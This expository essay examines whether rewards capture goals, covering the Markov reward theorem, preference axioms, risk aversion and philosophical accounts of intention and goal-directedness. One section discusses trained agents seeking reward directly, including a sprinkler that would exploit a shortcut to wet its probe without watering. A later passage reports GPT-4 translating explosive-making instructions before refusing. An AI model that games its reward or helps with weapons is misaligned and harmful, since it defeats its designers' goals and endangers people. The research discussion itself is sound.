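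A reward may define a goal well but guide learning badly, or the reverse. A single +1 at the end of a game defines winning exactly but gives little information about which moves were good. Silver and colleagues say that when experience is very long or endless, learning is impossible without feedback along the way. They also allow that an agent's internal reward may differ from the designer's goal, if that reward was chosen to serve the goal.

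The essay *Reward Is Not Enough* illustrates the conflict with the problem of designing the brain of a bird that should learn to sing well. The obvious training signal is a higher reward for a better song. But that reward also affects how the bird divides its time between practising and looking for food, so a signal strong enough to perfect the song might leave the bird hungry.

### Whether a trained agent wants its reward

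In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training an agent with a reward does not generally make the agent pursue that reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza.

Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the robot learns that pressing the button changes its behaviour. He sees no reason why the robot would then seize the button, since its training has strengthened processes concerned with rubbish, not the button.

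Training favours agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean it favours agents that want reward, because it equally favours anything correlated with reward. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly separates a goal that operates across generations from the goals an organism pursues within its lifetime, such as regulating its temperature. It accepts the reward hypothesis on the terms set by Bowling and colleagues, but challenges it at both levels.

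Another reply cites theorems showing that some learning algorithms eventually reach an optimal policy. On this view, an agent's other motives hardly seem to matter, because it will end up maximising reward anyway. Turner points out that these theorems depend on conditions that real agents do not meet, such as trying every action at least once, which would soon destroy the agent.

Turner's argument is weaker for agents that plan, and he later added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. One sprinkler trained with the reward for a wet probe might have learned only to open its valve when the soil looks pale. Another, trained with the same reward, might predict the reward from each available action and choose the action with the highest prediction. If both gain a way to wet the probe without watering the bed, the first may carry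 on as before, but the second has a reason to use it immediately, so it is natural to say that the second sprinkler pursues reward.

Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. He had argued that an agent would acquire other motives before it knew what reward was, but language models have already read about reward when this kind of training begins. He now thinks these models are more likely to pursue reward directly than he thought in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training alone to make them do so.

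The reward hypothesis could be true even if Turner is right about trained agents, because a reward can represent a goal that training fails to instil. The claim in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward requires many abilities could also be true, since an agent might need those abilities whatever its motives. But Turner's argument undermines the inference that, because an agent was trained on a reward for clearing rubbish, its purpose is to get that reward.

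Turner also claims more broadly that reward is not best understood as expressing how good outcomes are. This is plausible for a number used only to train an agent, but it does not apply to the auditor's reward function, which is used only to rank what a physician might do.

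## The view that reward fits only preferences that obey certain axioms

Bowling and colleagues identify five conditions, or axioms, that a purpose must meet for a reward to represent it, without accepting or rejecting the reward hypothesis. Four come from the theory of rational choice that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth, which concerns time, and even an ordinary purpose such as "do it exactly once" violates it.

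### Goals as rankings of gambles

On this view, a goal is a preference relation, or ranking, over gambles on finite histories. A history is a sequence of steps, each pairing an observation with an action. A gamble assigns a probability to each of several histories, such as 70% to a summer with a moist garden bed and 30% to a summer in which everything dies. A single history counts as a gamble that assigns it probability 1.

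The ranking is defined without reference to the environment, which only determines which gambles are open to the gardener. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) counts this separation as an advantage of starting from preferences, especially when the environment is complex or unknown. The separation also means that two policies leading to the same histories are equally good, even if they prescribe different actions in a situation that never arises.

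Bowling and colleagues need a rule for turning preferences between gambles into preferences between policies, because the histories are finite and a garden may go on for ever. They treat one policy as at least as good as another if, from some number of steps onwards, it always produces a gamble that is at least as good. Which policy is ahead may change for years, provided that it eventually stops changing. If it never does, the rule ranks neither policy above the other, even for a gardener who can rank every pair of gambles. Abel and Ho call this a natural way to understand a preference between policies, but only one of several.

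### The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

The notation A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

*Completeness* requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for any two gambles. Given a guaranteed dry week and a one in ten chance of losing every plant, the gardener must prefer one or find them equally good. People who think that some values cannot be compared therefore reject this axiom.

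*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A gardener who prefers roses to tulips, tulips to lilies and lilies to roses violates this axiom, and whichever of the three she plants, she would prefer one of the others.

*Independence* requires that A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the gardener prefers roses to tulips, and hail has a 30% chance of flattening the bed whichever she plants. She must still prefer to plant roses, because the risk from hail is the same in both cases.

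*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B. A gardener breaks this axiom if she wants better tomatoes but would not accept any chance, however small, of poisoning a neighbour to get them. No value of p makes a gamble between better tomatoes and a poisoned neighbour exactly as good to her as keeping the tomatoes she has.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation obeys these four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents it. This function assigns each history a number, and the utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The better of two gambles always has the higher utility. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to construct such a function. Suppose there are three possible summers: the bed stays moist throughout,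 it has one dry week, or everything dies. The moist summer is given a utility of 1 and the summer in which everything dies a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between those two is as good as the summer with one dry week. If that gamble has a 90% chance of the moist summer, the summer with one dry week has a utility of 0.9.

Independence then lets the gardener replace the dry week with its break-even gamble wherever it occurs. A gamble with a 50% chance of the moist summer, a 30% chance of the dry week and a 20% chance of the dead summer becomes one with a 77% chance of the moist summer and a 23% chance of the dead one, because 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.77.

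These axioms already yield a reward, if the reward may depend on the whole history. Let t stand for a single step and h·t for the history h followed by t. The reward for taking step t after history h is the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

The gardener who dreaded three dry days in a row used the same method, but she had to supply the score herself, whereas here her choices between gambles determine it. As before, the drawback is that the agent must remember the whole history, which may be more than it can store.

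*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows preferences to depend on the full history. One of its axioms requires a decision-maker to always agree with their future self once the next state is known. Together with its other axioms, this allows utility to be calculated recursively, from one period to the next, using rules that may still depend on everything that has happened.

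### An axiom about delay

For a reward that depends only on the current step, something must limit how the past affects comparisons between futures. Bowling and colleagues begin by asking how a mere ranking can express the size of a preference. Suppose that the gardener prefers A to B by as much as she prefers C to D. In utilities:

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)

Rearranging and halving gives:

½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C)

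Each side is now the utility of a coin toss, so the gardener is indifferent between the two tosses:

½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C

This expresses the equality of the two gaps without using any utilities. If the gap between A and B is α times the gap between C and D, the same steps lead to:

1/(1 + α) A + α/(1 + α) D ~ 1/(1 + α) B + α/(1 + α) C

We can check the formula against the three summers. The gap between the moist summer and the dry week is 0.1, a ninth of the 0.9 gap between the dry week and the dead summer, so α = 1/9. The formula then makes a 90% chance of the moist summer and a 10% chance of the dead one exactly as good as the dry week, which matches the break-even gamble.

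Now put the same step t in front of both A and B. The axiom that Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference* requires the gap between t·A and t·B to be γ(t) times the gap between A and B. Here γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on t but not on A or B. In terms of gambles:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

Suppose A is a good summer, B is a bad one and t is a day of weeding. If γ(t) = 1, each side is a coin toss between a good and a bad summer. On one side, the day of weeding delays the good summer, and on the other it delays the bad one. The gardener must be indifferent between the two sides. Her chance of weeding is one half in either case.

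If γ(t) = 0.9, the weights become 10/19 and 9/19, and the gardener is indifferent between two gambles. The first gives a 10/19 chance of a delayed good summer and a 9/19 chance of an immediate bad one. The second gives a 9/19 chance of an immediate good summer and a 10/19 chance of a delayed bad one. The slightly higher chance of a good summer in the first gamble exactly offsets the delay.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

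Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation obeys all five axioms if and only if a utility function of the following form represents it, where the empty history has a utility of 0:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. For a history of three steps, this gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is the same at every step, this is the standard discounted return.

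To prove that the axioms imply the equation, let A be any history h and B the empty history. Temporal γ-indifference then gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). The empty history has a utility of 0, so the γ(t)u(B) term vanishes, and calling u(t) the reward r(t) gives the equation. Conversely, for any histories A and B, applying the equation to t·A and t·B and subtracting cancels r(t) and leaves u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], which is γ-indifference written in utilities.

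Someone whose purpose obeys the axioms therefore knows that a Markov reward for it exists before trying to write one. She also has a way to find it. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that compares each step taken once with each step taken twice in a row. Because u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), if watering once is worth 1 and watering twice is worth 1.9, the discount factor for watering must be 0.9. (A step worth 0 needs a different comparison, since repeating it is worth 0 as well.)

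Conversely, anyone who writes down a Markov reward has accepted all five axioms, whether or not she has thought about them. Abel and colleagues conclude that designers should ask whether it is always appropriate to require a purpose to take this form. The theorem also saves effort, because a single broken axiom shows that no Markov reward will represent the purpose.

A constant discount factor, the usual choice, fits fewer purposes than one that varies from step to step.

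### Doing something exactly once

Suppose a gardener wants to fertilise the bed exactly once this season. One dose feeds the plants, but a second burns the roots and leaves her no better off than if she had done nothing. If a is a step in which she fertilises, then u(a) = 1 and u(aa) = 0, and doing nothing is also worth 0.

Since u(a) = 1, the reward r(a) must be 1. The theorem's equation then determines the utility of two doses:

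u(aa) = r(a) + γ(a)u(a) = 1 + γ(a)

The discount factor can't be negative, so u(aa) is at least 1. A Markov reward that makes one dose better than none therefore can't represent the second as harmful, and it makes two doses better than one whenever γ(a) is above 0.

The purpose violates γ-indifference, as an example shows without using utilities. Let both t and A be a dose of fertiliser, and let B be doing nothing. With γ(a) = 1, the axiom requires a coin toss between two doses and none to be as good as one dose for certain. But both outcomes of the toss defeat her purpose, and changing γ(a) changes only their probabilities.

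The other four axioms hold, because the gardener has a utility function and can rank gambles by their average utility. A history-dependent reward of 1 for the first dose, −1 for the second and 0 for any later dose also represents the gardener's preferences. This reward cannot be Markov unless the state records how many doses the bed has had.

This is an ordinary purpose. People want to pay a bill once, give a vaccine once and tell a joke once. In each case, doing it once removes the reason to do it again, whereas in the theorem's equation an earlier step can only reduce the importance of what follows or leave it unchanged.

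### Steps that magnify what follows

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh approach the problem through an axiom they call *memorylessness*. When two gambles start from the same state, their ranking must stay the same whatever happened on the way to that state. Combined with the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, this gives:

u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

The multiplier m(t) must be positive, but unlike the discount factor it can be greater than 1. Two utility functions rank all gambles alike only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive factor, plus a constant. Memorylessness guarantees that putting t first doesn't change the ranking of later gambles. The utility with t first therefore equals the utility without t multiplied by m(t), plus r(t).

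A promise could have a multiplier above 1. Suppose that bringing vegetables to the village fete is worth 1 more to the gardener than staying at home if she hasn't promised to bring them, and 3 more if she has. She prefers to bring them in both cases, so she satisfies memorylessness, but promising has a multiplier of 3. Bowling and colleagues' theorem excludes her purpose because its discount factor cannot exceed 1.

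To get an ordinary sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, *additivity*. It requires comparisons to survive a change in the past even when that past precedes only part of each gamble. A coin toss between a history h and nothing is obviously as good as a coin toss between nothing and h. Additivity allows t to go in front of h on one side and in front of nothing on the other:

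½(t·h) + ½(nothing) ~ ½t + ½h

In terms of utilities, additivity means that r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(h) is not 0. When memorylessness holds but additivity fails, as in the promise example, the agent needs both a reward and a multiplier for each step. Requiring m(t) = 1 still allows discounting, which can be represented as a chance that the process ends at each step.

The two results are closely related. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, γ-indifference is equivalent to additivity when γ(t) = 1 and to memorylessness when γ(t) can be any positive number.

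The multiplier does not help the gardener who wants to fertilise only once. If m(a) is positive, two doses are worth 1 + m(a), which is more than the value of one dose. A multiplier of −1 would make two doses worth 0, but it would break memorylessness. It would also make three doses worth 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1, the same as one dose, even though the roots would already be burnt.

### Caution about a running total

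A Markov reward can express some caution about risk. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2 million, although the gamble pays more on average. If the money arrives in a single step, a designer can represent this preference by making the reward for $2 million less than twice the reward for $900,000. Caution about a total that builds up over many steps is harder to represent.

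Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of preferring a policy that always gets a return of 5 to one that gets 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The risky policy has the higher average return, 5.5, but an agent that maximises the average *square root* of its return would choose the safe one, because √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. Economists often model risk aversion with such curves, where each extra unit adds less than the one before. Could some other Markov reward have a return equal to the square root of the original return?

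Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express the standard forms of risk aversion about another reward's return (exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utility) when the discount factor is fixed at 0.5 or more. If two Markov rewards put all infinite histories in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant. These utility functions keep the order but are nonlinear, so no new reward can reproduce them.

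The garden bed shows why no new reward can give returns equal to the square roots of the original ones. Let a moist day earn 1 and a dry day 0, with γ = 0.9. If only the first day is moist, the return is 1, and its square root is also 1. If only the first two days are moist, the return is 1.9, and its square root is about 1.38. To match these square roots, the new reward would have to give 0 for a dry day, so that a history of only dry days scored 0, and 1 for a moist day, so that the history with only the first day moist scored 1. Two moist days at the start would then score 1.9 rather than the required 1.38.

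An agent that maximises the average square root of its return is cautious in this way, but it still obeys all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, including independence, because it is maximising an expected utility. It breaks γ-indifference, because whether it accepts a gamble depends on what it has already collected. Without discounting, an agent that has collected nothing prefers a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. If it has already collected 100, it prefers the gamble, because the average of √111 and √100 is about 10.27, while √105 is about 10.25.

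A policy that depends only on the current state can't make this distinction. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a running total to the state solves the problem for many risk-sensitive aims.

Skalse and Abate mention an exception for tree-shaped environments, where there is only one way to reach each state. A designer can then transform the return in any way, because each final state determines the whole path to it. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in other environments. They therefore consider the result for all possible histories more relevant.

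Assuming a fixed discount factor rules out some preferences that a Markov reward could otherwise represent. Suppose a gardener's utility is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of moist days, regardless of when they occur. One moist day is worth 0.5 and two are worth 0.75. She is risk-averse, because she prefers one moist day for certain to an even chance of two or none, which is worth only 0.375. If γ can vary, a Markov reward represents her preferences exactly. Each moist day earns 0.5 and halves all later rewards, while each dry day earns 0 and leaves them unchanged. Two moist days then earn 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, however many dry days separate them.

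This works because an exponential curve makes the gardener equally cautious no matter how many moist days she has had. Past moist days shrink every later gap by the same factor, so they never reverse a preference. With the square root, she becomes less cautious as the total grows, and no choice of discount factors can reproduce that change.

### Whether rationality requires independence

Other cautious purposes do violate the independence axiom. One example, from Bowling and colleagues, is to maximise average return minus a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely the return is spread. Suppose a grower applies this to crates of fruit, with a penalty of 3 times the variance. In the first year, the weather gives her either one crate or none, with equal probability. In the second year, a crate is available, and she can pick it or let it rot.

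If she always picks the fruit, she ends up with one crate or two. The average is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the score is 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If she picks it only after a bad first year, she always ends up with one crate, so the variance is 0 and the score is 1. The second plan scores higher, so she lets the fruit rot after a good first year.

Yet she would prefer two crates for certain to one crate for certain. If each option is mixed with an even chance of the bad first year, her preference reverses, which violates the independence axiom. The reversal occurs at any penalty above 2.

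The usual defence of independence is that such reversals are irrational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh ask the reader to imagine that a coin has already decided between the shared outcome and the outcome that depends on the choice, but nobody has looked at it yet. If the coin selected the shared outcome, the choice makes no difference, and if it selected the other, the better option is the one the person prefers, so there is no reason to switch in either case.

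Bowling and colleagues add a weaker principle, *sequential consistency*, which follows from independence and which they find much harder to reject. The principle is that the best action after a given history should not depend on pasts that might have happened but did not. The grower violates this principle too. She is standing in front of ripe fruit after a good first year, and her only reason to leave it is a bad year that never came, so the defence seems right about her.

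They attribute the failure in this example to γ-indifference and propose adding information to the state. A Markov reward could then make the grower's policy optimal. But when the penalty is above 2, her preferences also violate independence, so no utility function can rank all gambles as she does, however much information the state includes.

A preference for fairness seems to violate the independence axiom. Suppose a gardener has one melon and two neighbours who want it equally. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Independence forbids this preference, because it implies that a gamble between two equally good outcomes is as good as each of them. A defender can reply that the coin toss is part of the history, so "received the melon after a fair toss" and "received the melon as a favour" are different outcomes. This reply keeps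 the axiom intact, but if any apparent violation can be explained by describing the outcomes in more detail, the axiom rules out much less than it seemed to.

Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists have also found that people's choices often depart from the von Neumann-Morgenstern model. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from how one behaves in pursuing it, so erratic choices need not show that the goal itself is incoherent. They accept that their theorem assumes people can express all their goals rationally. This leaves open what to say about someone who understands the axioms, thinks the matter over and still wants to toss the coin.

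Even a complete defence of independence would not justify γ-indifference. Nobody would call a gardener irrational for wanting to fertilise only once, or for growing bolder as her stores fill up. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh argue that memorylessness is reasonable where the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, because it should then also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. But a gardener may be able to predict tomorrow's bed from whether it is moist or dry today, while her preferences also depend on how many crates she has in the shed.

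## Purpose as a cause of action or as a pattern in behaviour

The axioms determine which purposes a reward can represent, but not what it takes to have a purpose. The gardener discussed earlier may be watering to keep the bed moist or to empty her rain barrel, which would crack in a frost if full. One evening the bed is dry and a frost is coming, so watering is optimal for both purposes. On the *causal view*, her purpose is whichever of the two led her to water. On the *interpretive view*, she has a purpose if assuming she has it is a good way to predict what she does, so only more of her behaviour could favour one purpose over the other.

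### Acting because of a reason

In the early 1960s, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. They thought that saying Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude did not mean that his decision caused him to kneel. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, which gives this example, attributes the overturning of that consensus mainly to the philosopher Donald Davidson and his 1963 paper. The view that reasons are causes has since become so dominant that it is often treated as obviously true.

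Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action, and take the action, without taking it for that reason. The gardener may want the barrel empty and know that watering will empty it, yet water only because the lettuces are wilting. Both reasons justify what she does. In the passage quoted in the course notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Davidson argues that this justification leaves out that she acted *because* of one reason and not the other. His opponents had suggested that giving a reason redescribes the action or places it in a pattern. Davidson replied that this explains nothing until somebody accounts for the "because", which he took to be causal.

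This is an argument to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how good the rival explanations are. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* argues that a causal theorist can explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another only by adding that some reasons motivate more strongly than others. Opponents of the causal view can say the same. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, agrees that these opponents have met Davidson's challenge, but defends the causal view on the ground that people often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if reasons cause actions and looks like a huge coincidence otherwise. This may show that reasons are generally causes, but it doesn't help decide which of the two reasons the gardener acted on that evening.

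An action can also be caused by a reason without being intentional. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss Davidson's own example of a climber who knows that he could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. His wish to live helped cause the movement, but he did not let go in order to live. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent had at least two actions to choose from, and they argue that the climber had only one at that moment. This gives the right answer only because they have already described the moment as one without a choice.

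In a 1987 book, Michael Bratman adds a stage between the reason and the action by treating intentions as parts of plans. A gardener who has decided to empty the barrel on Friday no longer weighs up each day whether to do it, but she still has to work out how. If she needs a hose, she will intend to fetch one. The planning account of purpose in privacy law is a causal view of this kind, since on that account an action's purpose depends on what the person was planning when choosing it.

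### Separating an intended effect from a side effect

One can turn the causal view into a calculation by asking what would remove the agent's reason to act. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the test that an agent intended to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to collect the money but only foresaw the loss of the car.

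The full definition, which builds on one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, applies the test to policies. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes that includes the one in question. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the same condition. Here U is the agent's utility, and the expectations use the agent's own beliefs about what causes what.

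Suppose the gardener cares only about the bed, and a moist bed is worth 1 to her. Watering is then worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. If rain were certain to soak the bed overnight, waiting would also be worth 1, so she intends to make the bed moist. If a neighbour were certain to drain the barrel, waiting would still be worth 0, so the empty barrel is a side effect. For a gardener who cares only about the barrel, the results are reversed, although she follows the same policy. Guaranteeing both the moist bed and the empty barrel would also make waiting as good as watering for the first gardener, but the moist bed is sufficient by itself, so the rule about smaller sets excludes the empty barrel.

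Sometimes no single outcome is sufficient. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing, he intends only to kill Rufus. Suppose instead that each death is worth 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 100, leaving aside the risk of prison. If only one death were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 50. Doing nothing is as good as planting the bomb only if both deaths are guaranteed, so Louis intends both, even though the act and its results are the same as in the first case.

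The answers depend on which alternatives the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a job that pays the same and would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her.

They also depend on how finely the modeller divides up events. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, she intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for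 someone who cannot imagine the man surviving the collision. This rule is reasonable, but it requires the modeller to know how the person thinks.

Ward and colleagues found a different fault in the earlier definition, which counts an outcome as intended only if it is the best outcome the agent considers possible. Suppose an algorithm recommends videos and gains utility when the user keeps watching. The best outcome for it is that the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot cause this. The earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends this outcome but not the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause. They therefore test outcomes separately in each set of circumstances, and prove that an agent can intend only what it believes its decision can affect.

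Neither definition fully captures Davidson's point. The gardener wants both outcomes but waters only because the lettuces are wilting. If each outcome is worth 1 to her, watering is worth 2, and waiting is equally good only when both outcomes are guaranteed. The definitions therefore imply that she intends both. They assume that she acts for the sake of everything she values, as someone who maximises expected utility would. A defender could leave the barrel out of her utility function, but would first have to know which reason she acted on.

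### Observing what the agent does when an outcome is guaranteed

An observer usually can't see an agent's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. The observer fixes the outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If the neighbour drains the barrel and the gardener still waters, emptying the barrel was not her intention. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the one based on beliefs and utilities if the agent acts optimally after every such intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

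They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed the coin in front of a program trained on this version, the program ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

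The results are harder to interpret when the change affects more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user, because it stopped once the user had the knowledge. But the added sentence also named the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating the first time, or that the new wording led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. If it didn't recognise the instructions, it never intended to teach anybody to make explosives.

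### Being well predicted by a purpose

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the strategy of treating something as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what its beliefs and desires make it rational to do. In his view, if this strategy predicts something's behaviour reliably and in detail, that is enough for it to really have beliefs and desires. It does not also need a particular kind of cause inside its head.

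In the passage reproduced on the course page *The intentional stance*, Dennett argues that human affairs contain patterns that persist through all sorts of physical disturbances, and that talk of beliefs, desires and intentions describes these patterns. He does not conclude that purposes are imaginary. He compares an Earthling, who predicts what people will do from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who can follow every physical movement but has no concept of either. The Martian would find it miraculous that the Earthling's predictions keep coming true. For example, if the gardener's watering can leaks, she will fetch a bucket. Someone who knows that she wants the bed moist can predict that the bed will be watered without knowing about the leak.

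The stance is more useful for some systems than for others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes three examples from Dennett. Someone who treats a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground still has to explain why it falls in a parabola, so physics predicts its path more easily. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For a computer that plays games well, the goal of winning is by far the shorter description.

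Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a probability. They call a system a *device* if the best description of it is a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if the best description is a goal that it pursues. If the observer begins with no preference between the two, then by Bayes' rule

P(agent | behaviour) = Mₐ / (Mₐ + M_d)

Here Mₐ is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over possible goals and degrees of competence, and M_d is their probability averaged over possible input-output rules.

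In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. Each of the four possible goals is to reach a particular balloon. A device looks up each move in a table, based on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are about 10¹⁴ such tables without randomness. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because the route was difficult enough that no simple table explained it better.

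Another path led towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Orseau and colleagues found that this was an agent's path if the observer allowed for agents that change their goals, and otherwise more like a device's. The triangle's moves were the same in both calculations, so the result depended on the observer's assumptions. The researchers accept this and describe their probability as subjective.

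### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does. To avoid assuming that the agent is perfect, they use a range of predictions, one for each level of competence. Each prediction is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility. For a single decision, it has the form

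π_β(a | s) = exp(β × E[U | s, a]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | s, b])

where the sum runs over all available actions b. At β = 0 the choice is completely random. As β increases, the best action becomes more and more likely, while negative values favour the worst one. With n available actions, the score of a policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where the expectation is over the states and actions that occur when the agent follows π. For a series of decisions, the terms are added up.

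In their main example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. Suppose that the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction is the one that also gives this a probability of 0.8, which requires exp(2β) = 4, so β = log 2, or about 0.69. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is log ½ = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The same calculation works for other mice:

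| Chance of heading for the cheese | Best β | Average log probability | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100% | ∞ | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0 | 0.69 |

The last row may be surprising, but a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, and neither is likely to behave that way by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

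In the gardener's case, the score is 0.69 for both the moist bed and the empty barrel, because each purpose predicts the watering perfectly. On the interpretive view this tie isn't a defect, since nothing she has done so far favours either purpose.

The score depends on what the observer measures. If the utility function can refer directly to the agent's actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that a reward can copy any policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as the state. A low score may only mean that the observer has overlooked the right variable.

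Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure can be objective. One of their objections is that in a grid without cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one pursuing cheese. They argue that the definition therefore makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. This objection seems weak against MEG, which gives every mouse in that grid a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, but it still means that knowing the goal does not help predict the mouse's behaviour.

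Their better objection is about detail. They ask how an observer could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They rewarded an agent for reaching any of several neighbouring squares on a grid and calculated its optimal policy. With three such squares, the score for the actual reward was 16.8. When a program searched for the utility function that best predicted the same behaviour, the score rose to 33.6. The agent always went to the nearest of the squares, so a narrower goal than the one it was optimising predicted its behaviour best. Someone who took the best predictor to be the agent's purpose would have been wrong about the reward, although on a strict interpretive view the agent had no other purpose.

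Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the same cheese. A mouse that walks away may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best response depends on which is true. To predict either mouse, the observer must model what each expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This growth limits what anyone can compute in practice, but it does not show that the mice have no goals.

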